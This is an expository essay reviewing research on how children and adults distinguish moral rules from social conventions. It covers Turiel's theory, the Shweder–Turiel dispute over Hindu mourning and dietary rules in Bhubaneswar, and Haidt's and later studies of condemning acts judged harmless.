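Nobes and Pawson also asked about cultural conventions, such as wearing clothes in public and saying "please." On average, the children thought these were no more changeable than moral rules. They were stricter about swearing, or about a man using the women's lavatory, than about refusing to share cookies or failing to help someone who had fallen over. These findings are hard to reconcile with social domain theory, which holds that children see conventions as more changeable and usually less serious than moral rules.

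In *Constraints on Conventions* (2020), Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer proposed an explanation for two findings. Children and adults say that people should not adopt certain conventions at all, and that some breaches of convention would be wrong even if the convention were gone. Both answers are puzzling if a convention is simply whatever an authority or a group decides. On Dahl and Waltzer's constraint view, people think that conventions can change, but only within limits set by other concerns, above all other people's welfare. A school could replace its blue uniform with a green one, for example, but not with one that left the children freezing in winter.

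Dahl and Waltzer ran four studies testing whether preschoolers and adults would accept changes to conventions. Both groups generally accepted changes that would hurt nobody and rejected those that would make someone suffer. If preschoolers already set such limits, they are applying their concern about harm to rules that a psychologist would classify as conventional.

The London results fit this view. Nobes and Pawson point out that the three cultural conventions the children treated most strictly, on swearing, public nakedness and the women's lavatory, all involve acts likely to upset someone. Turiel called cases in which breaking a convention has moral consequences "second-order events." But the cultural conventions may also have seemed strict because nobody in the stories had the authority to change them. Workers who can decide where their office keeps its crayons have no say in how everyone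 else should dress.

The constraint view makes the distinction between moral and conventional rules less sharp, because the same rule can count as either, depending on the change someone has in mind. Which side of the road to drive on is a convention, and a country can switch. But once everyone drives on the right, a driver on the left endangers people, and a switch that half the drivers hadn't heard about would be a disaster. Two children with the same concept of a convention and the same concern about harm may therefore disagree about whether a rule may be changed, because one is thinking of a harmful change and the other of a harmless one.

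The moral/conventional distinction therefore applies better to reasons than to rules. Children can distinguish "because it would hurt her" from "because that is how we do it" and still see both as reasons for the same rule. Turiel already allowed for mixed cases, so this amends his account more than it refutes it. But it suggests that mixed cases are common and that rules about purely arbitrary matters, like those Hardecker and colleagues studied, are unusual.

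### Reading rules into what people do

Children rarely see anyone make a convention. They see people shaking hands or wearing black to a funeral, and have to work out whether this is a habit, a preference or a rule. Young children have a strong tendency to assume it is a rule.

*Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) describes an extreme example. Three-year-olds watched a stranger take some junk out of a trash bag and, for no apparent reason, use a piece of wood to push a damaged snail shell. When someone else later handled the junk differently, the children protested. They did not protest if the stranger had indicated that the action was an accident.

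Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho studied the same tendency in older children using two imaginary groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, which behaved in different ways. They then introduced individuals who fit in with their group and others who didn't, such as a Hibble who played with the toys Glerks usually played with. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* reports that children from 4 to 13 thought group members should behave like the rest of their group and that it was bad if they didn't. These judgments weakened with age, and adults did not share them.

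The children inferred what a Hibble ought to do from what Hibbles do, although nobody had told them that Hibbles were supposed to play with certain toys. They may have taken the pattern as evidence of a social rule, but *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* complicates this explanation. In those studies, children aged four to nine also said that it was wrong for an animal to behave unlike others of its kind. An animal has no rule to break, so "wrong" may partly mean something like "not how a Hibble is meant to be."

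Tworek and Cimpian offer an explanation that covers both cases. In five studies with 629 children and adults, they found evidence that people tend to explain a pattern by the nature of the things involved and overlook history or accident. Someone who thinks that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful will easily conclude that giving roses is good. This conclusion depends on a factual belief about why the practice exists, so a person who learned that it was a historical accident would lose that reason for approving of it.

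Deference to adults is probably not the main reason young children follow conventions. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, three-and-a-half-year-olds at a pretend tea party chose the items they liked, then heard another person endorse different ones. They were more likely to give up their choice if the person described what group members "always" do than if the person stated a preference, and it made no difference whether that person was an adult or a child. Even so, they conformed only 28 percent of the time.

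A stranger pushing a snail shell can apparently establish a rule for three-year-olds, but they are much more demanding when they can watch a rule being made. Schmidt and Rakoczy report an experiment in which children and puppets had to settle on a rule for a new game. If everyone agreed, the children enforced the rule against a player who broke it. If anyone dissented, the children let players do as they liked, even when 90 percent had been in favor.

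The two results are consistent if children usually assume that a rule already exists and that the adult is following it. The stranger then only has to reveal a rule, not create one. In the new game, the children know there is no rule yet, so they look for an agreement, which they think must include everybody. This understanding is fragile, however. Schmidt and Rakoczy also describe five-year-olds who together made up rules for operating an apparatus, then taught them to newcomers as general facts about how one does it, without offering to renegotiate.

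### Respect, dismissal and respect again

A child who respects a convention because everybody follows it has a poor reason, and may give up the convention on noticing this. Turiel thought that this happened repeatedly. In the 1970s and 1980s he interviewed people aged 6 to 25 about matters such as calling teachers by their first names, and he described seven levels in their thinking. At every other level, people reject the reason they had accepted at the level before. Applied to titles such as "Mrs. Lopez," the levels run as follows:

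1. At six or seven, children think that people have to use titles for teachers because that is what people do.
2. At eight or nine, they notice that not everyone does, and conclude that common practice is no reason to use titles.
3. At ten or eleven, they think that pupils should use titles because the school has a rule and the people in charge need rules to keep order.
4. At twelve or thirteen, they see the rule itself as arbitrary and dismiss titles as nothing more than what the authorities expect.
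5. Between 14 and 16, they come to see society as a system of roles and think that titles mark the teacher's place in it.
6. At 17 or 18, they decide that society would run just as well without titles, which survive only out of habit.
7. Between 18 and 25, they conclude that shared habits are useful in themselves because they let people know what to expect from one another.

*How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* notes that preschoolers already know a teacher can let them use her first name. Over the next fifteen years, they change their view of whether there is any good reason to use her title when she hasn't given permission. Children may call titles pointless at both eight and twelve, but at twelve they are rejecting a better argument for using them.

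The evidence is better for some of these levels than for others. *The Development of Korean Childrens and Adolescents Concepts of Social Convention* describes the middle of the sequence as a finding of earlier American research. In middle childhood, children base conventions on a concrete idea of who is in charge, and in early adolescence they reject this. Young adolescents might be less dismissive in a society that expects more deference to elders. The levels also classify what people say in interviews, and the investigator has to decide whether "it's just a rule" expresses respect or contempt. Seven levels, some lasting only two years, is a lot of detail to draw from such material.

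Nobes and Pawson collected their data for another purpose, but the data allow a rough check on the first two levels. On a scale from 0 (OK) to 2 (very bad), children aged six and seven gave an average rating of 1.60 to a child who broke a cultural convention, and those aged eight and nine gave 1.36. Both groups averaged 1.64 for a child who broke a moral rule. The drop roughly matches the dip Turiel described, and for child offenders it was limited to conventions. When the offender was an adult, ratings of moral offenses also fell, though by less. None of the children was old enough to show whether respect for conventions returns at ten.

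Roberts, Gelman and Ho found a decline with no recovery, but this does not contradict Turiel. He held that respect for a convention returns when a young person finds a new purpose for it, and the researchers gave the children no purpose for the Hibbles' choice of toys.

If Turiel's sequence is even roughly right, a child's judgment that he ought to follow a convention weakens and returns as his beliefs about its purpose change. In the case of the stolen coat, by contrast, the child's view of stealing never changed. A thirteen-year-old who dismisses titles still knows that Mrs. Lopez is a teacher, but he has changed his mind about what titles are for, so he no longer thinks he ought to use them. At fifteen he thinks so again, for a reason he did not have at eleven.

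One could reply that children keep a more general commitment throughout, such as "follow rules that do some good," and change only their beliefs about which rules do good. Turiel's interviews can't rule this out because they concern particular conventions. Researchers could test it by interviewing the same children repeatedly from age eight to eighteen about both titles and a rule each child accepts as useful. If respect for the useful rule held steady while respect for titles rose and fell, the reply would be correct.

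## When communities share a value but not the facts

Two pupils may disagree about whether to call a teacher "Mrs. Lopez" because they have different beliefs about what titles are for. Communities can differ in a similar way. Most people in one town may believe that what a son eats can decide the fate of his dead father's soul, while nobody in another town has heard of this idea. If the towns disagree about whether a son was wrong to eat something, they may have different values, or they may share a value but disagree about whether the food affects his father's soul.

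The best-known dispute over this question began in 1987. Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller compared Americans with orthodox Hindus and argued that Turiel's account of morality did not fit the Hindus. Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups differed mainly in their factual beliefs. Both teams contributed to the essay collection *The Emergence of Morality in Young Children* (1987).

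### The son, the widow and the dog

The Hindus lived around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, in the eastern Indian state of Orissa. The Americans were Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighborhood near the University of Chicago. According to Shweder's later essay on the research, *Culture and moral development* (online edition, 2012), the participants included men, women and children aged five to thirteen. The Indian families were either Brahmans, members of the priestly caste, or "Untouchables," who rank lowest.

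Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller asked about many everyday practices, including forms of address, family sleeping arrangements, food, clothing and funerals. In one case, a man out walking kicks a dog sleeping on the road. In another, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. In a third, a widow eats fish two or three times a week.

Both groups thought that kicking the dog was wrong, and Shweder's team classified both groups' answers as moral. The Americans saw nothing wrong with what the son and the widow did. The Indians thought both had done something seriously wrong, and the team classified those answers as moral too. It classified hardly any of the Indians' judgments as conventional. Shweder's team concluded that people in Bhubaneswar moralize many acts that hurt nobody, treat nobody unjustly and violate nobody's rights.

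The two sides also disagreed about how children learn morality. Turiel thought that children worked much of it out for themselves. Shweder and other cultural psychologists held that parents and other "local guardians of the moral order" pass a culture's morality down to children (Wainryb, 2005, *Moral Development in Culture*).

Shweder's team identified moral judgments partly by asking whether someone who did the act should be stopped or punished. This is a problem because a Hindu who would stop the widow from eating fish might only think she was breaking an important local custom, which is why Turiel's criterion judgments leave such questions out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore casts doubt on whether the questions fairly tested Turiel's theory. The answers are good evidence that people in Bhubaneswar took the widow's diet seriously, but weaker evidence that they had almost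 no concept of convention.

Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, infer from the Indian study and a later one in Brazil that the distinction between morality and convention does not apply to these populations. But Wainryb cites research in many traditional societies, including Madden's 1992 study in India, as evidence that children there make both moral and conventional judgments and also think of people as having choices and rights of their own.

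### Adding the missing belief

Turiel, Killen and Helwig did not deny that the Hindus saw the son's meal as a moral matter. They argued that the Hindus saw it that way because they thought it did harm. Shweder and Miller had themselves reported, in an earlier paper, that people in Bhubaneswar believed a father's soul would not receive salvation if his son ate chicken the day after he died. With this belief added, the judgment can be reconstructed in four steps:

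1. It is wrong to do grave harm to your father.
2. A son who eats chicken the day after his father's death prevents his father's soul from being saved.
3. To lose salvation is a grave harm.
4. Therefore it is wrong for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death.

Most Americans would accept the first step, and they might accept the third if they believed in souls. They reject the second, an informational assumption about what happens when a son eats chicken. If this reconstruction is right, accepting the second step would lead an American to condemn the son too, without any change in moral values.

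The argument about the widow is longer. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish is a "hot" food that would increase her sexual appetite and might lead her to have sex. They believed this would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. A doctor could dispute the factual claims about fish and appetite. But the husband's spirit takes offense because he expects his widow to remain chaste, and anyone who condemns her on his behalf presumably thinks he is entitled to expect it. An American could accept everything the Hindus believe about hot foods and spirits and still think the husband is at fault. The reply therefore works better for the son's case than for the widow's, which seems to involve a disagreement about values as well as facts.

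Americans disagree in similar ways. In 1991, Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb published interviews with high school and college students about several disputed issues. Many who thought abortion was wrong said it harmed the unborn child, and many who condemned pornography believed it caused harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these beliefs to the Hindus' beliefs about the chicken, because people who hold them see harm where others see none. But abortion is another mixed case, because two people can agree about every biological fact and still disagree about whether a fetus is the kind of being that abortion can wrong.

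Bentahila and colleagues also discuss abortion, which some people regard as a personal choice and others as a moral offense. They object that Turiel's theory leaves out the beliefs that lead people to one view or the other. This is unfair to the 1987 reply, which is entirely about such beliefs. The reply does, however, take the beliefs as given, without explaining why people in Bhubaneswar think that chicken endangers a soul, or why they think this about chicken in particular.

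### Whether the reply can be tested

A determined psychologist could find a harm behind almost any condemnation. The victim could be a living person, a soul, an ancestor, the community or the offender's own character. Unless we limit what qualifies as harm, no answer from anyone in Bhubaneswar could be evidence against Turiel's view, and we would learn nothing about people there from the claim that they condemn what they think is harmful.

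The reply can be tested if researchers find out what people believe separately from what they condemn. If the reply is right, residents of Bhubaneswar who no longer believe that chicken endangers the soul should be less troubled by the son's meal than neighbors who still believe it. Someone who sincerely says that an act hurts nobody, living or dead, should not still treat it as a moral offense. Shweder's team assumed that the son's meal was harmless, and Turiel's team assumed that the Hindus thought it was harmful, but researchers need to ask each person. Haidt (1993) later did so and found that people's feelings predicted their moral judgments better than their beliefs about harm did.

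Even a perfect match between belief and condemnation would not show that the belief caused the condemnation, because the condemnation might come first. A man who has always found it shocking to eat meat during mourning may readily accept a story about souls that justifies his reaction. Intuitionist psychologists think moral judgment generally works this way, with factual beliefs added afterward as justifications. On their view, changing the beliefs should make little difference to the judgment.

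In *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions*, Rampy (2015) tried to test this with two experiments on American liberals and conservatives. In the first, participants said which considerations mattered to their moral judgments while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In the second, they read that the government of the United States, Iran or a fictional country called Kasbara had violated a minority's rights. The country made no significant difference to liberals' or conservatives' judgments in either experiment, which Rampy took as support for the intuitionists.

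These experiments are only loosely relevant to the Hindu case. A person may have very different beliefs about Iran and the United States and still think that violating a minority's rights does the same damage in both. Turiel's reply implies that a moral judgment will change only when a belief about harm changes. The closest equivalent would be an experiment that persuaded some participants, but not others, that a seemingly harmless policy had hurt people.

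In *Changing Beliefs About Corporal Punishment*, Robinson, Funk and colleagues (2005) measured what students training to be teachers believed about corporal punishment, then had them read research on its effectiveness and side effects. The students who changed their minds about whether they would use it as parents had also learned more about how ineffective it is. Those who were likely to switch from defending it to opposing it had thought of it as something like bad-tasting medicine, unpleasant but worthwhile. Such a person's case for hitting a child depends on the belief that it works. If they lose that belief, they can turn against the practice because of a concern for children that they had all along.

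However, the students were adults who had chosen to work with children, and they may have guessed what answer the researchers wanted. The study suggests that factual beliefs can support a moral judgment in some cases, but this is more likely with corporal punishment because people commonly defend it by its results. Few people in Bhubaneswar would cite experimental evidence to defend the rule that a son should avoid chicken.

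### How children judge people with other beliefs

Turiel's frequent collaborator Cecilia Wainryb studied informational assumptions in much of her research, beginning with *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (Wainryb, 1991). Her 2005 review cites that study and several later ones as evidence that children and adults judge an act in light of what they understand the relevant facts to be. In the later studies, she and her colleagues often asked the slightly different question of how children judge someone who acts on beliefs the children reject.

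Suppose a teacher gives a snack to the girls in her class but not to the boys. She might think boys deserve less than girls, which is a moral belief, or she might think boys don't get hungry in the morning, which is a factual belief. In both cases the boys go without, and most children would disagree with the teacher's reason. If children distinguish moral beliefs from factual ones, they should judge the two cases differently.

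Wainryb and Ford (1998), in *Young Children's Evaluations of Acts Based on Beliefs Different from Their Own*, interviewed 60 children, 20 each at ages three, five and seven, about potentially harmful or unfair acts. The characters acted on a moral belief the children did not share, a factual belief they did not share, or a factual belief they shared. Children of all three ages took the factual beliefs into account. The five- and seven-year-olds also judged the same practice more favorably when it was based on a factual belief they did not share than on a moral belief they did not share.

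By age five, children treat a mistake about the facts differently from a mistake about right and wrong. But they still usually said that acts based on beliefs different from their own were wrong. One explanation is that children judge an act by what they themselves believe, but judge the person by what that person believed. A child who knows that boys get hungry will think the teacher has left them hungry, whatever she believed, but may also think she meant well.

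A larger study supports this explanation. In *Tolerance and Intolerance*, Wainryb, Shaw and Maianu (1998) studied tolerance of disagreement in 160 people, in four groups with average ages from about 7 to 20. Participants of every age were most tolerant of someone holding a belief they disagreed with, less tolerant of expressing it, even less tolerant of the people who acted on it, and least tolerant of the acts themselves. They were more tolerant of people with different information than of people with different values.

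Older participants were more tolerant of dissenting beliefs and speech than younger ones. Participants of all ages were intolerant of the practices, though somewhat less so when a practice was part of another culture.

These results suggest that just learning what Hindus in Bhubaneswar believe about souls would not lead an American child to condemn the son. The child would probably think better of the people who condemn him, since they are worried about his father, but would still see nothing wrong with eating the chicken. A Hindu child might think that an American son had done his father terrible harm without knowing it. Even if each child understood the other's reasoning, they would still disagree about whether the son should have eaten the chicken.

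But children may be lenient toward factual mistakes because they think a mistaken person has better intentions than a person with bad values, so this leniency is not direct evidence that their own condemnations depend on facts. *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children*, by Ochoa, Rodini and Moses, reports two studies. In the first, which had 64 participants, five-year-olds who better understood that people can have false beliefs gave mistaken but well-meaning characters more credit for their intentions. A child could give that credit even when the rule in question was one she accepted entirely on her parents' authority.

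Children may also treat a belief about the soul differently from a belief about hunger. Heiphetz, Spelke and Banaji (2013) found that children aged five to ten, like adults, distinguish religious beliefs from both factual beliefs and preferences. A child might say that a person who thinks boys never get hungry is wrong, but be less sure that only one side can be right about what becomes of the dead. If so, the second step of the argument about the chicken differs somewhat from an ordinary informational assumption, even for people who accept it.

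### What a Hindu child has to learn

The reply to Shweder attributes the belief about salvation to people in Bhubaneswar generally. An adult there has probably heard the reason for avoiding chicken many times, but a five-year-old may have learned only that a son in mourning must not eat it. Both would say that a son who ate chicken did wrong, but the adult might be thinking of harm to the father while the child is thinking of a broken rule. Researchers therefore can't infer what the children mean by "wrong" from the adults' beliefs, and would have to ask the children what happens to the father if his son eats chicken.

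Research on how Indian children explain their moral judgments uses a classification that Shweder developed after the Bhubaneswar study. Bentahila and colleagues describe it as three kinds of ethics. The ethic of autonomy protects individuals, their freedom and their rights. The ethic of community protects the group and the duties that go with people's roles in it. The ethic of divinity protects the soul and whatever else is spiritual in people and nature. Shweder thought all three were universal but that cultures gave them different weight.

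*Moral reasoning among children in India* describes a study of 144 children in middle childhood and early adolescence, from richer and poorer families. The younger children already used the ethic of divinity. The older children used the ethic of community more than the younger ones did and drew on a wide range of Indian concepts of duty. Children from richer families used the ethic of autonomy more than those from poorer families.

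Indian children can therefore give religious reasons fairly early, which makes it more plausible that some of the children in Bhubaneswar were thinking of the father's soul. But the ethic of divinity includes both "his father's soul will suffer" and "it is a sin," and only the first involves a victim. Researchers would need to separate these two kinds of reason to test Turiel's reply.

The older children's concepts of duty are harder to reconcile with the idea that communities share their values and differ over facts. A twelve-year-old who has learned what a son owes his father may have acquired a new obligation, or a much fuller idea of an old one, without any new beliefs about cause and effect. Wealth also affected how much weight children gave to individuals, within a single country and presumably among many children of the same religion.

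Even if every Hindu child believed that the soul was in danger, Turiel would still have to explain where the belief came from. A child can see that hitting hurts, but as Rottman and Kelemen (2012) point out, she cannot learn this way when an offense has no tangible consequences. She could watch many sons eat chicken without ever seeing a soul lose salvation. Somebody has to tell her, which is much closer to Shweder's view of moral learning than to Turiel's. The reply may therefore save Turiel's definition of morality, but only if he concedes that children learn part of their morality from what adults tell them about the world.

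*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* accepts this and tries to keep harm at the center of its account. It describes offenses against purity, such as eating pork, as "higher-order harms," which depend on a particular worldview as well as a concern about harm. Children already dislike suffering, so it is easy to teach a child not to bite her sister. A rule against pork is harder to teach because the child must first learn the worldview that makes sense of it. Toddlers who hate to see anyone suffer will willingly touch feces. The paper uses this difference to explain why children acquire purity rules later and why such rules vary more between societies.

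If this version of the argument is right, children should need at least part of the worldview before they condemn the act. Some evidence suggests that they don't. Rottman (2017) found that children quickly came to judge unfamiliar and apparently harmless acts as wrong after hearing various kinds of morally relevant testimony, and that the effect lasted. Rottman asks how new generations of Hindus learned to regard beef so differently once their religion had come to treat cows as sacred. If children take up condemnation this readily, they could have learned to condemn eating beef largely from a few disapproving remarks by adults, and learned the theology later.

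A defender of Turiel could answer that children who hear an adult condemn a strange act assume it must hurt somebody, even if they can't say whom. That is possible, since children generally expect adults to have reasons. But if a child's belief in harm is only "it must be bad somehow," then it comes from the condemnation and cannot be its basis. The order in which children learn the verdict and the reason therefore matters, and an interview with a ten-year-old who already knows both cannot show which came first.

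### One town, several opinions

So far the argument has treated the people of Bhubaneswar as though they all thought alike. Wainryb objects to this habit, which she finds throughout cultural psychology. She argues that people in every society disagree about its customs, and that those with less power often see them differently from those with more. A widow who has to give up fish, for example, may not agree with the neighbors who think she should.

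Wainryb supports the point with studies she and Turiel conducted among the Druze, a religious community in northern Israel whose families give most of the authority to men. Both men and women said that a wife or daughter should give in when her husband or father objected to what she wanted to do. Although they agreed on this, most of the women and girls also said that the men's demands were unfair and violated their rights. They said that a woman who refused might be divorced, thrown out of the house or physically harmed.

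A Druze girl who says "she should obey him" may thus mean that obedience is right, or that disobedience is dangerous. The same could be true of someone in Bhubaneswar who says a widow should not eat fish. If the neighbors would shun her for it, eating fish would do harm, though the harm would come from the neighbors rather than from her husband's spirit. Neither side in 1987 considered this third explanation of the verdict, which requires no unusual beliefs about food or the dead.

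In 1998, Shweder and Usha Menon gave a different account of the women of Bhubaneswar. The women felt unappreciated, complained loudly and dragged their feet, but Menon and Shweder described them as actively upholding a moral order that values chastity, duty and self-discipline above liberty and equality, not as resisting it. Wainryb replies that Menon and Shweder never explain what real resistance would look like, and that women in traditional societies have risked beatings, the loss of their children and even death to escape customs they thought unjust.

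The two descriptions could fit different women, or the same woman at different times. Wainryb has strong evidence that women resent some customs, but most of it concerns other communities and customs more burdensome than a rule about fish. Still, it shows that researchers should compare people within Bhubaneswar as well as comparing the town with Chicago. Two widows in the town with the same beliefs about hot foods might disagree about whether the rule is fair, and an average for the whole town would hide that disagreement about values.

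### Revising theories of minds and groups

If children's moral judgments depend on what they believe, much of moral development might consist of learning more about the world. The psychologists Marjorie Rhodes and Henry Wellman have developed this idea into a general account of moral learning. They propose that children have intuitive theories of how minds and social groups work, and that their moral judgments change as they revise these theories in response to evidence. An intuitive theory is a set of connected beliefs that a child uses to explain and predict what people do, much as younger children use a single idea of heaviness to predict how objects behave.

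The account applies most easily to beliefs about minds. A child who doesn't yet understand that people can be mistaken has no way to excuse someone for a mistake. Once she understands this, she can judge the person more leniently while caring just as much about harm. The study by Ochoa and colleagues fits this account: five-year-olds who understood false beliefs better judged mistaken characters more favorably. But the study compared different children of the same age. To show that revising a theory changes moral judgment, researchers would have to teach some children about false beliefs and see whether their judgments changed more than those of children who weren't taught.

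Rhodes and Chalik (2013) conclude from their experiments that children see social categories as marking "intrinsic interpersonal obligations." Children think that members of a group owe each other certain treatment because they belong to it, whether or not anyone has made a rule. They use these categories to predict how people will relate to members of their own group and of other groups.

Which categories matter to children seems to depend partly on learning. Rhodes and Chalik cite research in which preschoolers often did not treat race as a sign that people were fundamentally alike, or use it to predict how someone would think or behave. Other researchers have divided preschoolers into new groups by shirt color and found that the groups affected the children's feelings and behavior. A child can therefore change her view of who owes what to whom by learning who belongs together. If a boy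 thinks that only members of his team must look after each other, and then learns that the new girl has joined, he will conclude that he must look after her too, while his commitment to teammates stays the same.

He might instead come to think that he should look after children on every team. Rhodes and Wellman could describe this as a revision of his theory of groups, because he no longer believes that people owe help only to their teammates. That belief was partly moral, so he changed a moral commitment when he revised the theory. There is reasonably good evidence that children reason with such theories, but calling moral learning "theory revision" leaves open whether the child has learned a new fact or adopted a new value.

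The same ambiguity affects the rules in Bhubaneswar. A Hindu boy who learns that his neighbors are Muslims might decide that a son in their family may eat chicken after his father's death. His reason could be a belief about souls, that a Muslim father's soul is in no danger, or a belief about obligations, that Muslims have no duty to keep Hindu mourning rules. To help tell these apart, a researcher could ask him whether the Muslim father's soul would be safe, and then whether a Hindu son could eat chicken if his own father's soul were safe.

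## Condemnation without harm, and harm without the moral pattern

Neither side in the dispute over Bhubaneswar had asked people whether the acts they condemned hurt anybody. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog*, asked 180 adults and 180 children this question in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, fairly wealthy Porto Alegre in the south and poorer Recife in the northeast. The study tested whether people would morally condemn acts they said were harmless.

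### Asking who was hurt

The researchers wrote stories about private acts that they expected people to find disrespectful or disgusting. A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then gets too busy to go. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in a hiding place. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before he cooks and eats it. For comparison, everyone heard about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing, a boy who ignores his school's uniform rule, and a man who eats with his hands.

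After each story, the interviewer asked how wrong the act was and why, whether it hurt anyone, and whether seeing it would bother the participant. Two more questions tested for moral judgment: whether the person should be "stopped or punished in any way," and whether both customs were OK if the act was common in one country and never done in another.

The children were 10 to 12 years old and the adults 19 to 26. The table shows the average percentage of the supposedly harmless stories that each group condemned.

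| Group | Children: stop or punish | Children: wrong in any country | Adults: stop or punish | Adults: wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 97 | 93 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, richer | 85 | 82 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 58 | 86 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, richer | 42 | 58 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 69 | 72 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, richer | 34 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

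Among adults, social class mattered far more than city. The richer adults were all university students, and students in Recife had more in common with students in Philadelphia than with poorer people in their own city. Class also overlapped with other differences. In Philadelphia, for example, all the poorer participants were Black and all the richer ones white. But the gap between richer and poorer adults was still large in Porto Alegre, where all the participants were white.

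Haidt later wrote that the variation between social classes was much greater than the variation between Brazil and the United States. This describes the adults better than the children. On the question about stopping or punishing, children in Recife averaged 91 percent and children in each of the other cities averaged about 50 percent. The difference by class was smaller, with poorer children averaging 75 percent and richer children 54 percent.

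Beliefs about harm do not explain these differences. Adults mentioned a possible victim in 38 percent of cases and children in 39 percent. The adults usually meant the person who did the act, such as the man with the chicken, who might get sick. The researchers then set aside every case in which a participant saw harm or said the act wouldn't bother them. In the remaining cases, the poorer children in Recife always said that the act was wrong in any country, while the richer children in Philadelphia said so 35 percent of the time.

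It is less clear that the children in Recife were making moral judgments. Eighty percent of the poorer children also said that eating with one's hands was wrong in any country, and 87 percent said the same about the boy without a uniform. On this question they did not reliably distinguish either act from pushing someone off a swing. Perhaps they think of table manners and uniforms as moral matters, or perhaps they say that almost any irregular behavior is wrong when an adult asks.

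The researchers had worried about this after pilot interviews in which many children condemned every breach of convention, possibly to show that they were good. They therefore began each interview by explaining that some customs can differ between countries. They also replaced eight children who would not say it was perfectly OK for a girl to go for a walk dressed all in blue. These precautions probably helped, but a child who accepts blue clothes may still guess that the interviewer wants to hear that eating the dog is wrong.

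The children condemned more than the adults did, although they were no more likely to see a victim. In 69 percent of cases, the children said the act would be wrong in any country, compared with 39 percent for adults hearing the same or similar stories. If people become more permissive between 11 and 21, it is probably not because they stop believing these acts are harmful. But this comparison is between different people, and many of the private-school children may never go to the kind of university where the researchers recruited the richer adults.

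Haidt and colleagues also compared how well harm and feeling predicted condemnation. In the seven groups that condemned the most, people's answers about other countries matched their answers about whether an act would bother them 70 percent of the time, and their answers about harm 56 percent of the time. In the four most permissive groups, the figures were 55 percent for bother and 66 percent for harm. They concluded that morality is closely tied to harm in some communities and not in others.

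Part of this contrast may be arithmetic. Suppose a group condemns most of the stories, is bothered by most of them and sees harm in only a few. Its answers about being bothered will match its condemnations more often than its answers about harm will, even if all three are unrelated. In a group that condemns few of the stories, answers about harm will match more often for the same reason.

As a reason for condemning the woman with the flag, one child hesitantly suggested that the flag might clog the drain. Haidt and colleagues suspect that people often condemn an act first and look for a harm afterward. If so, even people who name a victim may have condemned the act for some other reason.

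### Whether the answers were moral judgments

Like Shweder's team, Haidt and colleagues asked about punishment, but people may also want to punish breaches of convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to Haidt's study, and the study's results support it. Sixty percent of the adults wanted to stop or punish the boy without a uniform, but only 17 percent said the custom would be wrong in another country.

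The differences between groups remain without the punishment question, because they also appear in the answers about other countries. But the interviewers never asked whether someone in charge could make the act OK. A child in Recife might think cleaning with the flag is wrong in every country but that a government could allow it.

Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) suggested another explanation for the class differences, that some participants found it hard to imagine the existing rules no longer applying. They found that American adults who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even if everyone in a society had agreed to allow it. They speculated that poverty had impaired the reasoning of Haidt's poorer participants, but did not themselves compare richer and poorer people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises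 skepticism. Four-year-olds can usually imagine a principal allowing pajamas, so it would be surprising if many adults could not.

Some studies did ask about authority. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) report in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* that Mordecai Nisan found in 1987 that children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave most of the moral pattern of answers about mixed-sex bathing and about calling a teacher by his first name. But these children might have believed that mixed bathing hurts somebody, just as people in Bhubaneswar believed that a son's meal could hurt his father.

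Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016), in *Are there different moral domains*, combined Turiel's questions with Haidt's question about harm. They gave each of 266 university students in Mongolia two of twelve short stories. Students who thought an act was wrong then said whether it would still be wrong if an authority they trusted said otherwise, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone thought it was fine. Answering yes to both questions counted as the moral pattern. The students also said whether the act had hurt anyone or been unfair to anyone.

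Of the 40 students who said it was wrong to clean a toilet with the Mongolian flag, 34 gave the moral pattern. Thirty of those 34 answered both follow-up questions, and 14 of the 30 saw neither harm nor unfairness. This looks like strong evidence against Turiel, though some students may have misunderstood the question about another country. The researchers meant to ask about people with different views, but these students may have pictured a Mongolian cutting up the Mongolian flag abroad.

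The results are weaker for the more shocking stories. Most students who condemned a man for eating his dead dog gave the moral pattern, but only 3 of 23 saw neither harm nor unfairness. Six others said he had hurt nobody but had been unfair to someone, presumably the dog. In a story about a man with a stomachache who relieves himself in an empty Buddhist temple, only 3 of 28 saw neither harm nor unfairness.

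A better counterexample came from a story about someone eating noodles by hand at a school canteen, which the researchers had included as a breach of convention. Of the 27 students who thought this was wrong, 18 gave the moral pattern. Thirteen of the 17 who answered the follow-up questions saw neither harm nor unfairness. These numbers are small, but they show that some adults give Turiel's full moral pattern about an act they consider harmless and fair.

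Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) asked similar questions of 566 students in Shenyang, China. Eighty-seven percent gave the moral pattern for spitting and 67 percent for cursing, compared with 58 percent for hitting someone with a ruler. Across all 21 stories, the best predictor of the moral pattern was whether students thought the act was uncultured, and the next best was harm.

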